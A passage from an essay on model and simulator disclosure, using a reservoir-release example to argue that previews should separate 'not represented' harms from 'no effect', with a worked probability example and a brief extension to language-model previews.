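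The numerical rules are harder to transfer. The NRC can ask whether an omission adds 1% because reactor assessments share a few main measures, such as the rate of core damage. A dam's effects on crops, perch and flooded tracks have no common unit. Someone has to decide how many dead perch are acceptable before anyone can say whether the omission is small.

### Separating "not represented" from "no effect"

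The people who build a simulator often know best what it leaves out, and credibility standards call for them to write it down. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, requires developers to document the model's intended use, assumptions, simplifications and operating limits. Anyone who presents results for a decision must report what is known about the uncertainty in those results and warn if the work went outside the assumptions or limits. The standard also includes a way to rate credibility based on factors such as the quality of the input data, comparisons with reality and the model's history of use.

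Such a record would give the reservoir's reviewers grounds to object when a planner chooses between outlets using a simulator built for questions about supply, although developers can disclose only what they know.

The disclosures are also of little use in a manual that reviewers don't open, so the preview itself should include them. For the plan that uses the lower outlet, it could look like this:

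| Quantity | Preview for tomorrow |
|---|---|
| Stored volume | 94.8 |
| Flow below the dam | 15 (the farm track floods above 12) |
| Overflow from the reservoir | No effect |
| River temperature | Not represented |
| Harm to fish | Not represented |
| Harms not on this list | Not assessed |

An ordinary chart would show nothing about overflow or fish, although the two blanks mean different things. Suppose 20% of similar releases kill fish. If the simulator modeled fish, warned of harm in 90% of harmful cases and raised a false alarm in 10% of harmless ones, then "no effect" would lower the chance of harm from 20% to 2.7%. "Not represented" leaves it at 20%. A reviewer who reads "not represented" as "no effect" therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about seven.

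Software can make the same mistake. If an automatic check fills missing values with zero, a plan with no figure for fish deaths passes any limit on fish deaths. The check should treat "not represented" as a separate result, and either block the plan or send it to someone who can find out about the river. "No effect" should appear only where the variable has passed a known-harm test. Otherwise, the temperature line, which is based on air temperature, would show no effect for every cold release.

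Language models don't have a fixed list of variables, so their previews need different labels. "Asked, none predicted" would mean that the prompt named the harm and the model predicted that it would not happen. "Not asked" would mean that the prompt never mentioned the harm.
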